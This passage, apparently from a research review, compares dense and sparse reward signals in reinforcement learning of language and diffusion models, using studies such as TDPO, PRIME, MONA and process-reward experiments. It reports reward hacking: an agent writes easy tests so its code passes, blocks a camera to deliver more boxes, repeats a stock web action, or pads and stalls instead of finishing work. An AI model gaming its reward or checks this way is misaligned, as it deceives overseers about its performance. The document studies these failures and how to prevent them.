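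Repeated text shows overoptimization more directly. During training, one answer about earthquakes repeated its last sentence several times. The segment-level reward model gave the repetitions consistently low scores, while a token-level reward model kept giving high scores to some of their words. A policy trained to maximize the sum of such scores can increase its reward by repeating itself. Yin and colleagues suggest that a token often lacks a clear meaning until later tokens complete it, and a reward model that reads from left to right scores each token without access to the later ones.

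This single example doesn't show that finer feedback is worse in general. On all three base models in the study, token-level rewards led to a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval than one score per response, though the difference on Phi3-mini was less than a point. But the example does illustrate a drawback of very small units, which is that the judge has to evaluate fragments that may be neither good nor bad on their own.

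### Rewards during image generation

The most direct claim that step rewards reduce overoptimization comes from a paper on image generation, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The diffusion model in the paper turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each of 50 steps. The usual training method, DDPO, scores only the finished image and applies that score to every step. The paper proposes a method called TDPO, which gives each step its own reward.

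"Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models" compares TDPO, which gives feedback at each denoising step, with DDPO, which gives feedback only on the finished image. Each method trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to maximize one learned score, such as a rating of how attractive an image is. The paper uses other learned scores in place of a gold reward and plots them against the training score. This comparison is fair because every method optimized the same score of finished images. TDPO learned faster than DDPO, and at a given training score its images generally did better on the other scores.

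TDPO made 100 updates from each batch of images and standard DDPO made 2, so the researchers also tested DDPO with 100. This sped up DDPO but made its overoptimization worse, even at the same training score, so faster training alone doesn't explain the harm. The two DDPO versions also had different learning rates, which may explain part of the difference. TDPO used the same learning rate as the 100-update version and still beat it, so its advantage wasn't due to slower training.

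It probably wasn't due to denser rewards either. TDPO defines the reward for a step as

final reward − predicted final reward

where a small network makes the prediction from the partly finished image. That is an advantage with a learned baseline, which can reduce noise but adds no rewards, so the density is still one. TDPO also groups its updates differently, so that each one uses many images at a single denoising step, which Zhang and colleagues expect to reduce overfitting. Overoptimization decreased further when they periodically reset the active units of the prediction network, which has nothing to do with density.

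A later study casts doubt on this result. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with several methods until their images had an attractiveness score of about 6.0, then compared them on 12 other measures. TDPO did worse than DDPO on eight of these, including ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference that had favoured TDPO in the original study. The ImageReward score was 0.916 before training, 0.897 after DDPO and 0.676 after TDPO. Neither study is conclusive, because they used different versions of Stable Diffusion and Yan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the benefit of TDPO clearly isn't robust.

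Their own method, SGPO, gives different rewards at different stages of generation. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise, gives middle steps the finished image's score plus a bonus for exploration, and penalizes late steps for departing from the image the original model would have produced. At nearly the same attractiveness score, SGPO raised ImageReward to 0.998 and did better than DDPO on all 12 measures.

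Each step has its own reward here, but the rewards also serve different goals. The late-stage penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. When the researchers tested the stages separately, the middle one contributed most to learning and to the variety of the images. In that stage, the method applies the attractiveness score only at steps where it can still influence the image, so the policy receives the flawed proxy at fewer steps than under DDPO. If this is why overoptimization decreased, the result supports choosing carefully where to apply a proxy rather than applying it more often.

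### Keeping the judge up to date

Dense feedback can also fail because the judge stays fixed while the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) addresses this with PRIME, a method that keeps training the judge along with the policy.

PRIME's judge is itself a language model. Its reward for a token is

β · log(judge's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token)

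where β is a fixed scale. The logarithms add up over a response to β times the log ratio for the whole text, and training adjusts the judge so that this total predicts whether the final answer is right. The judge therefore learns from answer checks alone but gives a score for every token. After each batch, the researchers check the policy's new answers and use the results to update the judge before updating the policy. They add its token rewards to the reward for a verified answer.

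When the researchers froze the judge instead, it gradually became less accurate at telling the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones, which they attribute to overoptimization. Judges they kept updating were more accurate throughout. Both kinds of judge scored every token, so the difference came from the updates, not the density of the feedback.

An outcome reward model can also go out of date, and developers can refresh it in the same way, by labelling the policy's latest responses, so this remedy is not specific to step-level feedback. PRIME makes it practical for dense rewards by avoiding the need to relabel every step by hand after every batch. It reached the same training reward in about 40 per cent of the updates required when rewarding verified answers alone. But PRIME needs a dependable answer check for every new response, and a task with such a check already has an outcome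 reward that is hard to exploit. For open-ended writing, where overoptimization is more of a problem, fresh labels would have to come from people or from another imperfect judge.

### Fresh text for a fixed teacher

Refreshing the data can help even if the judge never changes. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies a student model that learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which is about as dense as feedback can be. The teacher is an imperfect proxy, so the student might get closer to it by copying its faults.

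To measure teacher hacking, the experiment used a third model, the oracle, whose outputs were treated as the truth. The teacher learned from the oracle, and the student learned from the teacher. The student's distance from the teacher is the proxy measure, and its distance from the oracle is the gold measure. Teacher hacking occurs when the proxy distance keeps falling while the gold distance rises. This is the overoptimization curve turned upside down, because lower is better for both measures.

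Hacking occurred when the student trained on the same fixed set of responses on every pass, but not when each pass used new responses. This held whether the teacher or the student generated the new responses, so the protection didn't depend on correcting the student's own mistakes. Tiapkin and colleagues identify the diversity of the data as the key factor. Measures that required less computation also helped, such as using more varied prompts or generating a larger fixed set in advance.

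The feedback was equally dense in all these runs, so density can't explain why some went wrong. But the experiment shows that very dense feedback from an imperfect source needn't cause overoptimization. It also suggests a warning sign that requires no gold measure. With fixed data, the distance from the teacher at first shrank as a power law in the amount of training, and hacking appeared when the distance stopped following that law.

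A student that copies its teacher perfectly ends up exactly as far from the truth as the teacher. If the student starts out closer to the truth, successful imitation must eventually make it worse, even with fresh, varied data. Fresh data therefore protects best when the teacher is much better than the student, as it usually is when developers compress a large model into a small one. Training against a reward model has no comparable stopping point, because a policy can keep raising its score long after its responses stop improving.

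### Approving steps without rewarding their consequences

Step-level feedback can also stop a policy from planning towards a flawed outcome reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each step by how useful it expects the step to be in the long run. Training credits the step only with that score and any immediate reward, so the policy has no incentive to look ahead itself.

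In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so the reward rose while the programs got worse. With MONA, another model judged the tests before anyone ran the program, and the first model didn't learn to make them easy to pass.

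The extra score alone might not have been enough. Suppose, for example, that the overseer gives easy tests 0.2 and thorough tests 0.8, the program always passes easy tests but passes thorough ones only 60 per cent of the time, and passing is worth 2 points. Easy tests would then still earn more on average, 2.2 points compared with 2.0.

| Tests | Approval | Average reward for passing | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
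|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training credits the choice of tests with all the reward that follows, so it favours easy tests even when the overseer disapproves of them. MONA favours thorough tests, however much reward the policy gets for passing them. Both methods give the policy the same two rewards at the same two points and differ only in how they assign credit, so the protection comes from the credit rule rather than from dense feedback. MONA still needs dense feedback, because a step that can't earn credit from the final outcome needs a score of its own.

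A second experiment used a small grid world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent was supposed to deliver only one box, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could deliver others. Blocking the camera increases reward only at later steps, so MONA gave the agent no incentive to do it unless the overseer approved of the move.

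The overseer has to judge a step by its expected results rather than its actual ones. If it approved the tests only after the program passed, the approval would reward the earlier step for the outcome, and the incentive to write easy tests would return. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that work within a single step. A policy could still learn to write tests that look thorough to the overseer but check very little, which is ordinary overoptimization of a step judge.

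This protection also limits what the model can learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce an odd-looking step because it leads to a better result, whereas MONA reinforces such a step only if the overseer recognizes its value in advance. With a weak overseer, the gold reward may therefore level off below the peak that ordinary training reaches before it starts exploiting the proxy.

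## Training runs that compare dense and sparse rewards

A good judge of steps may raise the peak gold reward and a weak one may lower it, so experiments are needed to show how density affects training. Several studies have trained the same model with both dense and sparse rewards. A controlled test would use the same judge in both runs and give the sparse run the sum of the step scores at the end, but none of these studies did this. Most changed the reward's total, source or weight along with its density, and few kept measuring the gold reward past a peak.

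### The price of step credits

Singh and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 1,668 training runs on six small Qwen and Llama models. For their main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the harder problems in MATH. The sparse runs rewarded only correct final answers, while the dense runs added the success-based step credits, which they estimated from trial completions at five cut points in each solution. The gold measure was the share of correct answers on 200 test problems, with eight attempts at each.

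After the same number of updates, the dense runs were 1.5 points more accurate than the sparse runs, but the trial completions used most of the token budget. At equal tokens, the dense runs ended 14.3 points lower in the first five runs and 14.9 points lower in twelve new ones. At equal training time, they were 7.8 points lower. This gap is smaller because a GPU can generate many short completions at once, so they take less time than their token count suggests.

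The researchers then reduced the computation needed to estimate the credits by sampling fewer completions from each cut point. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was than in the sparse runs.

| Completions per cut point | Deficit at equal tokens | Deficit at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

These deficits come from too little training, which is almost the opposite of overoptimization. With four completions per cut point, the dense runs had reached about 26 per cent accuracy when the tokens ran out, compared with about 41 per cent for the sparse runs, and were still near the start of the curve. The deficits matter to a developer with a fixed budget, but they don't show where the gold reward peaks.

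A further experiment trained four dense methods for at least as long as the sparse runs took to use up their tokens. None was ahead of the sparse runs at equal training time. The version with four completions was 3.3 points behind, and the version with one was 1.1 points behind, which could be chance. One method used changes in the estimated chance of success as advantages and made four updates from each batch. Its accuracy rose fastest at first, then levelled off near 45 per cent, slightly below the 46.7 per cent of the sparse runs. Dense feedback may have sped up early progress and limited the accuracy the method could reach. However, making four updates per batch had lowered the outcome-only method's score by 5.9 points in small pilots, so the reuse of each batch may explain the plateau just as well.

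Singh and colleagues also avoided most of the extra computation by using a small predictor that estimated the chance of success from the model's internal activations, so training needed no trial completions. When they set each segment's credit to the change in this prediction, accuracy at equal tokens was 0.4 points lower than in the sparse runs, and they could rule out a difference of more than 2 points. Of the study's comparisons, this one comes closest to changing only reward density, and its result is roughly what shaping theory predicts for a policy that already has a reasonable baseline.

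Dense rewards should help most on problems that the model nearly always fails, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same outcome reward. The researchers tested this on a set of problems where 89 per cent of groups had identical outcomes. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points with the outcome reward alone and fell by 1.7 points when step credits were added. Three runs of each are too few to establish that the step credits did harm, but there was no sign of the expected benefit. Even a stronger maths model could finish only 13 per cent of the problems it tried, so progress on them is hard to measure.

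### Overoptimization or oversized steps?

The runs with a heavy weight on the step credits look more like overoptimization. They come from a separate set of experiments that used 32 updates, a learning rate ten times as high and no KL penalty. Accuracy is the share of 200 problems the model solves when it always writes the most probable next token.

| Weight on step credits | Runs | Change in accuracy during training | Difference from outcome reward alone |
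|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | +5.6 | |
| 0.25 | 14 | +5.1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 14 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.9 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.8 | −6.4 |
| 4 | 6 | −4.9 | −10.5 |
| 5 | 8 | −7.1 | −12.4 |
| 4, credits shuffled | 5 | +2.2 | −3.8 |

(The runs at a weight of 5 scaled the credits by a different rule, so the other rows are easier to compare with one another.)

Two further runs at a weight of 5 saved checkpoints during training. One is the run in which accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent on a sample of 100 problems. In the other, accuracy fell from a peak of 27 per cent to 15.5 per cent.

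A policy that has moved so far in KL and is getting worse fits the description of overoptimization. The results with shuffled credits seem to support this reading. Shuffling the credits within each solution, which keeps their sizes, reduced the loss at a weight of 4 from 10.5 points to 3.8, so the size of the credits alone doesn't explain the damage.

But these runs give the policy little to overoptimize. The researchers centred the credits, so no solution can earn a higher total from them, and when the policy is its own prover, accurate credits push it the same way on average as the outcome reward does. The policy could exploit the credits only if they contained systematic errors. A learned judge should make more of these errors, yet credits from a process reward model trained on step labels lowered the score by 13.3 points at a weight of 5, about the same as the 12.4 points lost with the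 success estimates. Both figures have wide margins of error, so this is only weak evidence.

The usual signs of exploitation are missing too. Responses stayed within 1 per cent of the length in the low-weight runs, and degenerate text didn't become more common. A policy that exploits a reward normally converges on one behaviour, as the mathematics models did with padding or "Thank you", but here the policy's choices became much more random, with entropy rising from 0.21 to 0.58. One of the eight runs at a weight of 5 and two of the six at a weight of 4 were never more accurate than before the first update.

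The rival explanation is that heavy credits made the policy move too far at each update. Training on outcomes alone can fail this way. In the main recipe, doubling the learning rate lowered the outcome-only runs' final accuracy by 3.4 points and tripling it lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, although the second figure is very uncertain.

The researchers used Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every reward by five hardly changes the length of a step. Putting more weight on one part of the reward does change the direction of the steps, and the policy travels further over many updates if the steps agree than if they are random and largely cancel. Accurate credits push the policy the same way in batch after batch and shuffled ones don't, so the shuffled runs may have done less harm simply because the policy moved less. Singh and colleagues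 acknowledge that the steps could differ between the two kinds of run.

Their evidence about the direction of the credits is also weaker than it first appears. They measured the cosine between the direction the credits pushed the model and an estimate of the direction that improves accuracy, looking only at the part of an update that rewards for whole solutions can't produce. The cosine never fell below 0.969, where 1 means identical directions. But the credits and the estimate came from separate sets of trial completions, all limited to 200 tokens, although a solution could have 380. A partial solution that needs another 250 tokens therefore counts as a failure in both. The high cosine rules out random error in the credits as the cause of the fall, but not an error that both measurements share.

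So far, oversized steps seem the better explanation, but not by much. Runs on a 7-billion-parameter model fit neither explanation neatly. Three of five runs collapsed at weights of 5 and 8, but none collapsed at weights of 12 and 16, where accuracy rose by about 15 points on average. The third run in the controlled test, with outcome rewards and matching growth in KL, would distinguish the two explanations.

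### An agent that kept looking

The video-editing experiment in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* shows a more convincing rise and fall. It trained Qwen3.5-9B to make parts of film trailers in four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The last kind, Fine Cut, took the untrained model about 87 turns on average. The outcome reward scored the finished work. For some tasks, a formula compared it with the released trailer, and for others the score relied partly or wholly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the process reward, a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked each turn −1, 0 or +1.

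The experiment compared three ways of training for 50 updates: on the outcome reward alone, with a constant weight of 0.5 on the process reward, and with a weight that faded to zero between updates 20 and 30. The faded run started from the constant run's checkpoint at update 20. The table gives scores on tasks from six films not used in training.

| Training | Fine Cut | All tasks | Attempts that ran out of budget |
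|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Constant process weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Faded process weight | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

In the constant-weight run, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools and inspecting footage, making about three times as many calls as in the outcome-only run, and often ran out of budget before it delivered anything. It ended up worse at shot selection than the untrained model. Gradually reducing the weight preserved most of the agent's careful inspection and got it to finish.

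Most of the benefit was on Fine Cut, where the faded run gained 0.141 over the untrained model and the outcome-only run gained 0.050. On the other three kinds of task, the two runs were almost level, averaging 0.568 and 0.559. One explanation in the paper is that long attempts mix good and bad turns, and an outcome reward doesn't distinguish between them. The judge marked 36 per cent of the untrained model's turns on Fine Cut as negative, compared with 9 to 12 per cent elsewhere, which supports this explanation.

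The failure differs from the padding that Gao, Xu and colleagues saw in their mathematics model, where every extra step raised the return. Here, training compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, so an extra turn earned nothing on average. The cause may be the judge's instructions, which assigned +1 for new information relevant to the task and 0 for routine file operations. If one attempt inspects another shot at turn 40 while a second saves its answer, the first can receive the higher mark, even though an attempt that never saves an answer gets an outcome reward of zero.

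This is good evidence that a process reward can make the peak come after fewer updates. Over the last ten updates, the average outcome reward during training was 0.257 with the constant weight and 0.356 with the outcome reward alone. However, the process reward used a separate judge and different criteria, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of density. The agent might have learned the same habits if it had received the sum of its process scores at the end of each attempt. Each method also had only one training run, and the four evaluations of each model measure only the variation from sampling answers, not the variation between training runs. The outcome score was both a training reward and the gold measure, so any flaws in it would go unnoticed.

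The paper also tested feedback on every token, given by a frozen copy of the model with access to extra information. When that information was reference answers, the trained model scored 0.277, no better than before training. When it was another model's suggestions for the next action, the score fell to 0.044 and the trained model almost stopped reasoning. These runs used a different objective and an eighth as many attempts per update, so they are a poor test of density's effect, but they show that a model can learn very little from very frequent feedback.

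### Partial credit for web actions

In *WorkForceAgent-R1*, Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to operate office software through web pages. They split each task into single decisions, in which the model receives a page and its earlier actions and writes the next action. Their sparse reward gave 1 point for exactly the right action and 0.1 for the right type of action, such as a click, with the wrong target. A correctly formatted response earned another 0.1. They compared the sparse reward with a "fully dense" reward, which gave partial credit for textual similarity to the right action, and a "piecewise dense" one, which used similarity only for the action's parameters.

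With the fully dense reward, the average reward quickly rose to nearly 0.6 and then fluctuated, while responses shrank to almost nothing. The model had learned to repeat a common action from its prompts, click('a324'), regardless of what the page showed. If the right action is click('a417') and similarity is the share of matching characters, click('a324') matches 10 of 13 characters and scores 0.77. But clicking the wrong button is usually useless, however similar the buttons' labels are in the code. With the piecewise reward, the model kept writing actions without stopping after its answer should have ended.

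Zhuang and colleagues found that the sparse reward gave more stable training and a better agent. But all three rewards arrived once per decision, so the experiment varied how much credit a wrong answer gets without changing the reward density. It shows that a flawed proxy can fail quickly, but the same similarity score would have been just as easy to exploit if the model had received it at the end of a whole task.

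Partial credit does not always have this effect. In programming experiments where models could cheat on their tests, models rewarded for the share of tests passed began cheating slightly later than models rewarded only for passing every test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When step checks beat answer checks

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report the largest advantage for process rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on primary-school word problems from GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions over 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also trained on mixtures of process and outcome rewards.

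| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

A ten-point lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. Luck in training could still explain part of it, since each row comes from a single run. The dip at a process weight of 0.1 may indicate how much results vary between runs, unless a small process reward is worse than none.

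The process reward gave the model a single share-of-steps score for each response, so the feedback was no more frequent, but it contained more information. Reference solutions include the method as well as the answer, and a response with a wrong answer can still get credit for its correct steps. This partial credit helps a weak model, which often gets no answer right in a group of five attempts.

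Palandye and colleagues also examined the reasoning in 45 solutions from several of the models. They judged 22 per cent of the process-only model's solutions to be logically well formed, compared with 40 per cent for the outcome-only model and 56 per cent before training. (The abstract claims the reverse.) The process-only model's solutions were also the furthest from the reference length, and only 64 per cent of its steps earned the process reward, compared with 77 per cent for the model that had never trained on that reward. With 45 problems these figures are rough, but they suggest that the process-only model got more answers right by writing more, while more of its steps went wrong. Its accuracy at the end of training was the highest of any run, so the final answers show no sign of overoptimization, though there may have been some if the gold reward is sound reasoning.

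An older experiment gave mixed results. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train the now outdated OPT-1.3B against reward models trained on OpenAI's human step labels. One reward model scored whole solutions and another scored single steps. The researchers combined the step scores into one reward at the last token by taking their average, product, maximum or minimum.

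The best of these rules, the maximum, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 33 per cent in relative terms, but every version of the step judge lowered accuracy on the harder MATH problems. The whole-solution judge raised accuracy on MATH by up to 18 per cent in relative terms but lowered it on GSM8K. Although taking the minimum kept PURE stable for much longer than a sum did, it hurt performance on both sets here. This may be because a small judge often misjudges correct steps, which would make the minimum a very noisy reward.

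Because Pan and colleagues merged the scores, the rewards in their runs were also equally dense. The contrast between process and outcome supervision was weaker than those terms suggest, because the labels for the whole-solution judge recorded whether a solution contained a wrong step. The experiment is best read as an early sign that the rule for combining scores matters.

### The right amount of process reward

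*SCRIBE* (2026), a more recent study of tool-using models, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a weighted average of process and outcome rewards and found that an intermediate process weight worked best. With a process weight of 0.3, the model solved 95.8 per cent of a 500-problem subset of MATH. With 0.7, it solved 82.7 per cent, and accuracy on a harder competition set fell from 63.3 to 33.4 per cent. A weight of 0.1 was also worse than 0.3 on both sets. The two weights sum to one, so the poor result at 0.7 may come from too much process reward or too little outcome reward.

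Palandye and colleagues saw accuracy increase with the process weight over most of its range, but Singh and colleagues saw no clear effect until the weight passed 1. These patterns are hard to explain by density, because changing the weight doesn't change how many scores a response receives. They make more sense if the best weight depends on how reliable the process reward is and on what the outcome reward leaves out.

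*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about clinical evidence, in some versions by calling other agents. The process reward covers which agents they call, which the outcome reward does not. Adding it to the outcome reward improved final accuracy in four of six settings. In one multi-agent setting, a model trained on the outcome reward alone made the right calls only 8 per cent of the time, less often than before training. With both rewards, it made them 46 per cent of the time, and final accuracy held steady at about 73 per cent. These results don't suggest that accuracy peaked earlier with the process reward, but a comparison of final accuracy could easily miss an earlier peak.

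### Varying the number of scores

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies density more directly than any of these. Each attempt at a task received 0, 1, 3 or 8 scores from a process reward model, at evenly spaced points. More scores lowered the training loss and could substitute for more attempts. Doubling the scores per attempt while halving the number of attempts changed the loss by at most half a percentage point.

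This experiment is useful for planning how to allocate a limited number of labels, but it has two drawbacks for studying overoptimization. It added the process scores to the outcome reward, so an attempt with eight scores had a different total from an attempt with one. It also tracked loss rather than a gold reward, which could have revealed overoptimization by rising and then falling while the process scores kept improving.

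No published study seems to have fitted gold-reward curves for both a dense and a sparse proxy of equal accuracy. Aouad and colleagues proposed the most recent law for gold reward, but all their proxies score whole responses. The experiments that vary reward density do not include fitted gold-reward curves. The table shows how each training comparison differs from a controlled test with equally accurate proxies.

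| Study | What "denser" meant | Gold measure | Yardstick | Result of the denser reward | Departure from the controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main runs | Credits for six segments | Accuracy on new problems | Updates, tokens, time | 1.5 points ahead at equal updates, 14.3 behind at equal tokens, 7.8 behind at equal time | No flawed judge, no clear peak |
| Singh and colleagues, weight tests | The same credits at several weights | Accuracy on new problems | Updates, with KL for a few runs | No clear effect up to a weight of 1, 12.4 points behind at 5 | No outcome-only run at equal KL |
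| *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* | A mark for every turn | Score of the finished edit | Updates | Outcome fell after update 30; fading the marks out prevented most of the harm | Different judges, one run each |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Partial credit for similar text | Correct web actions | Updates | Rapid reward hacking | Equal density, different reward |
| Palandye and colleagues | Share of correct steps | Final answers | Updates | 10 points ahead | Equal density, extra information, one run each |
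| Pan and colleagues | Step scores merged into one | Final answers | End of training | Better on easy problems with some rules, worse on hard ones | Equal density, different judges |
| *SCRIBE* | More weight on process rewards | Final answers and tool use | End of training | Best at a weight of 0.3 | Density constant, both weights change |
| *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* | Added rewards for agent calls | Final accuracy | End of training | Ahead in four of six settings | New criterion, no curve |
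| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 0 to 8 step scores per attempt | None separate from the loss | Compute | Lower loss | Total reward changes, no gold curve |
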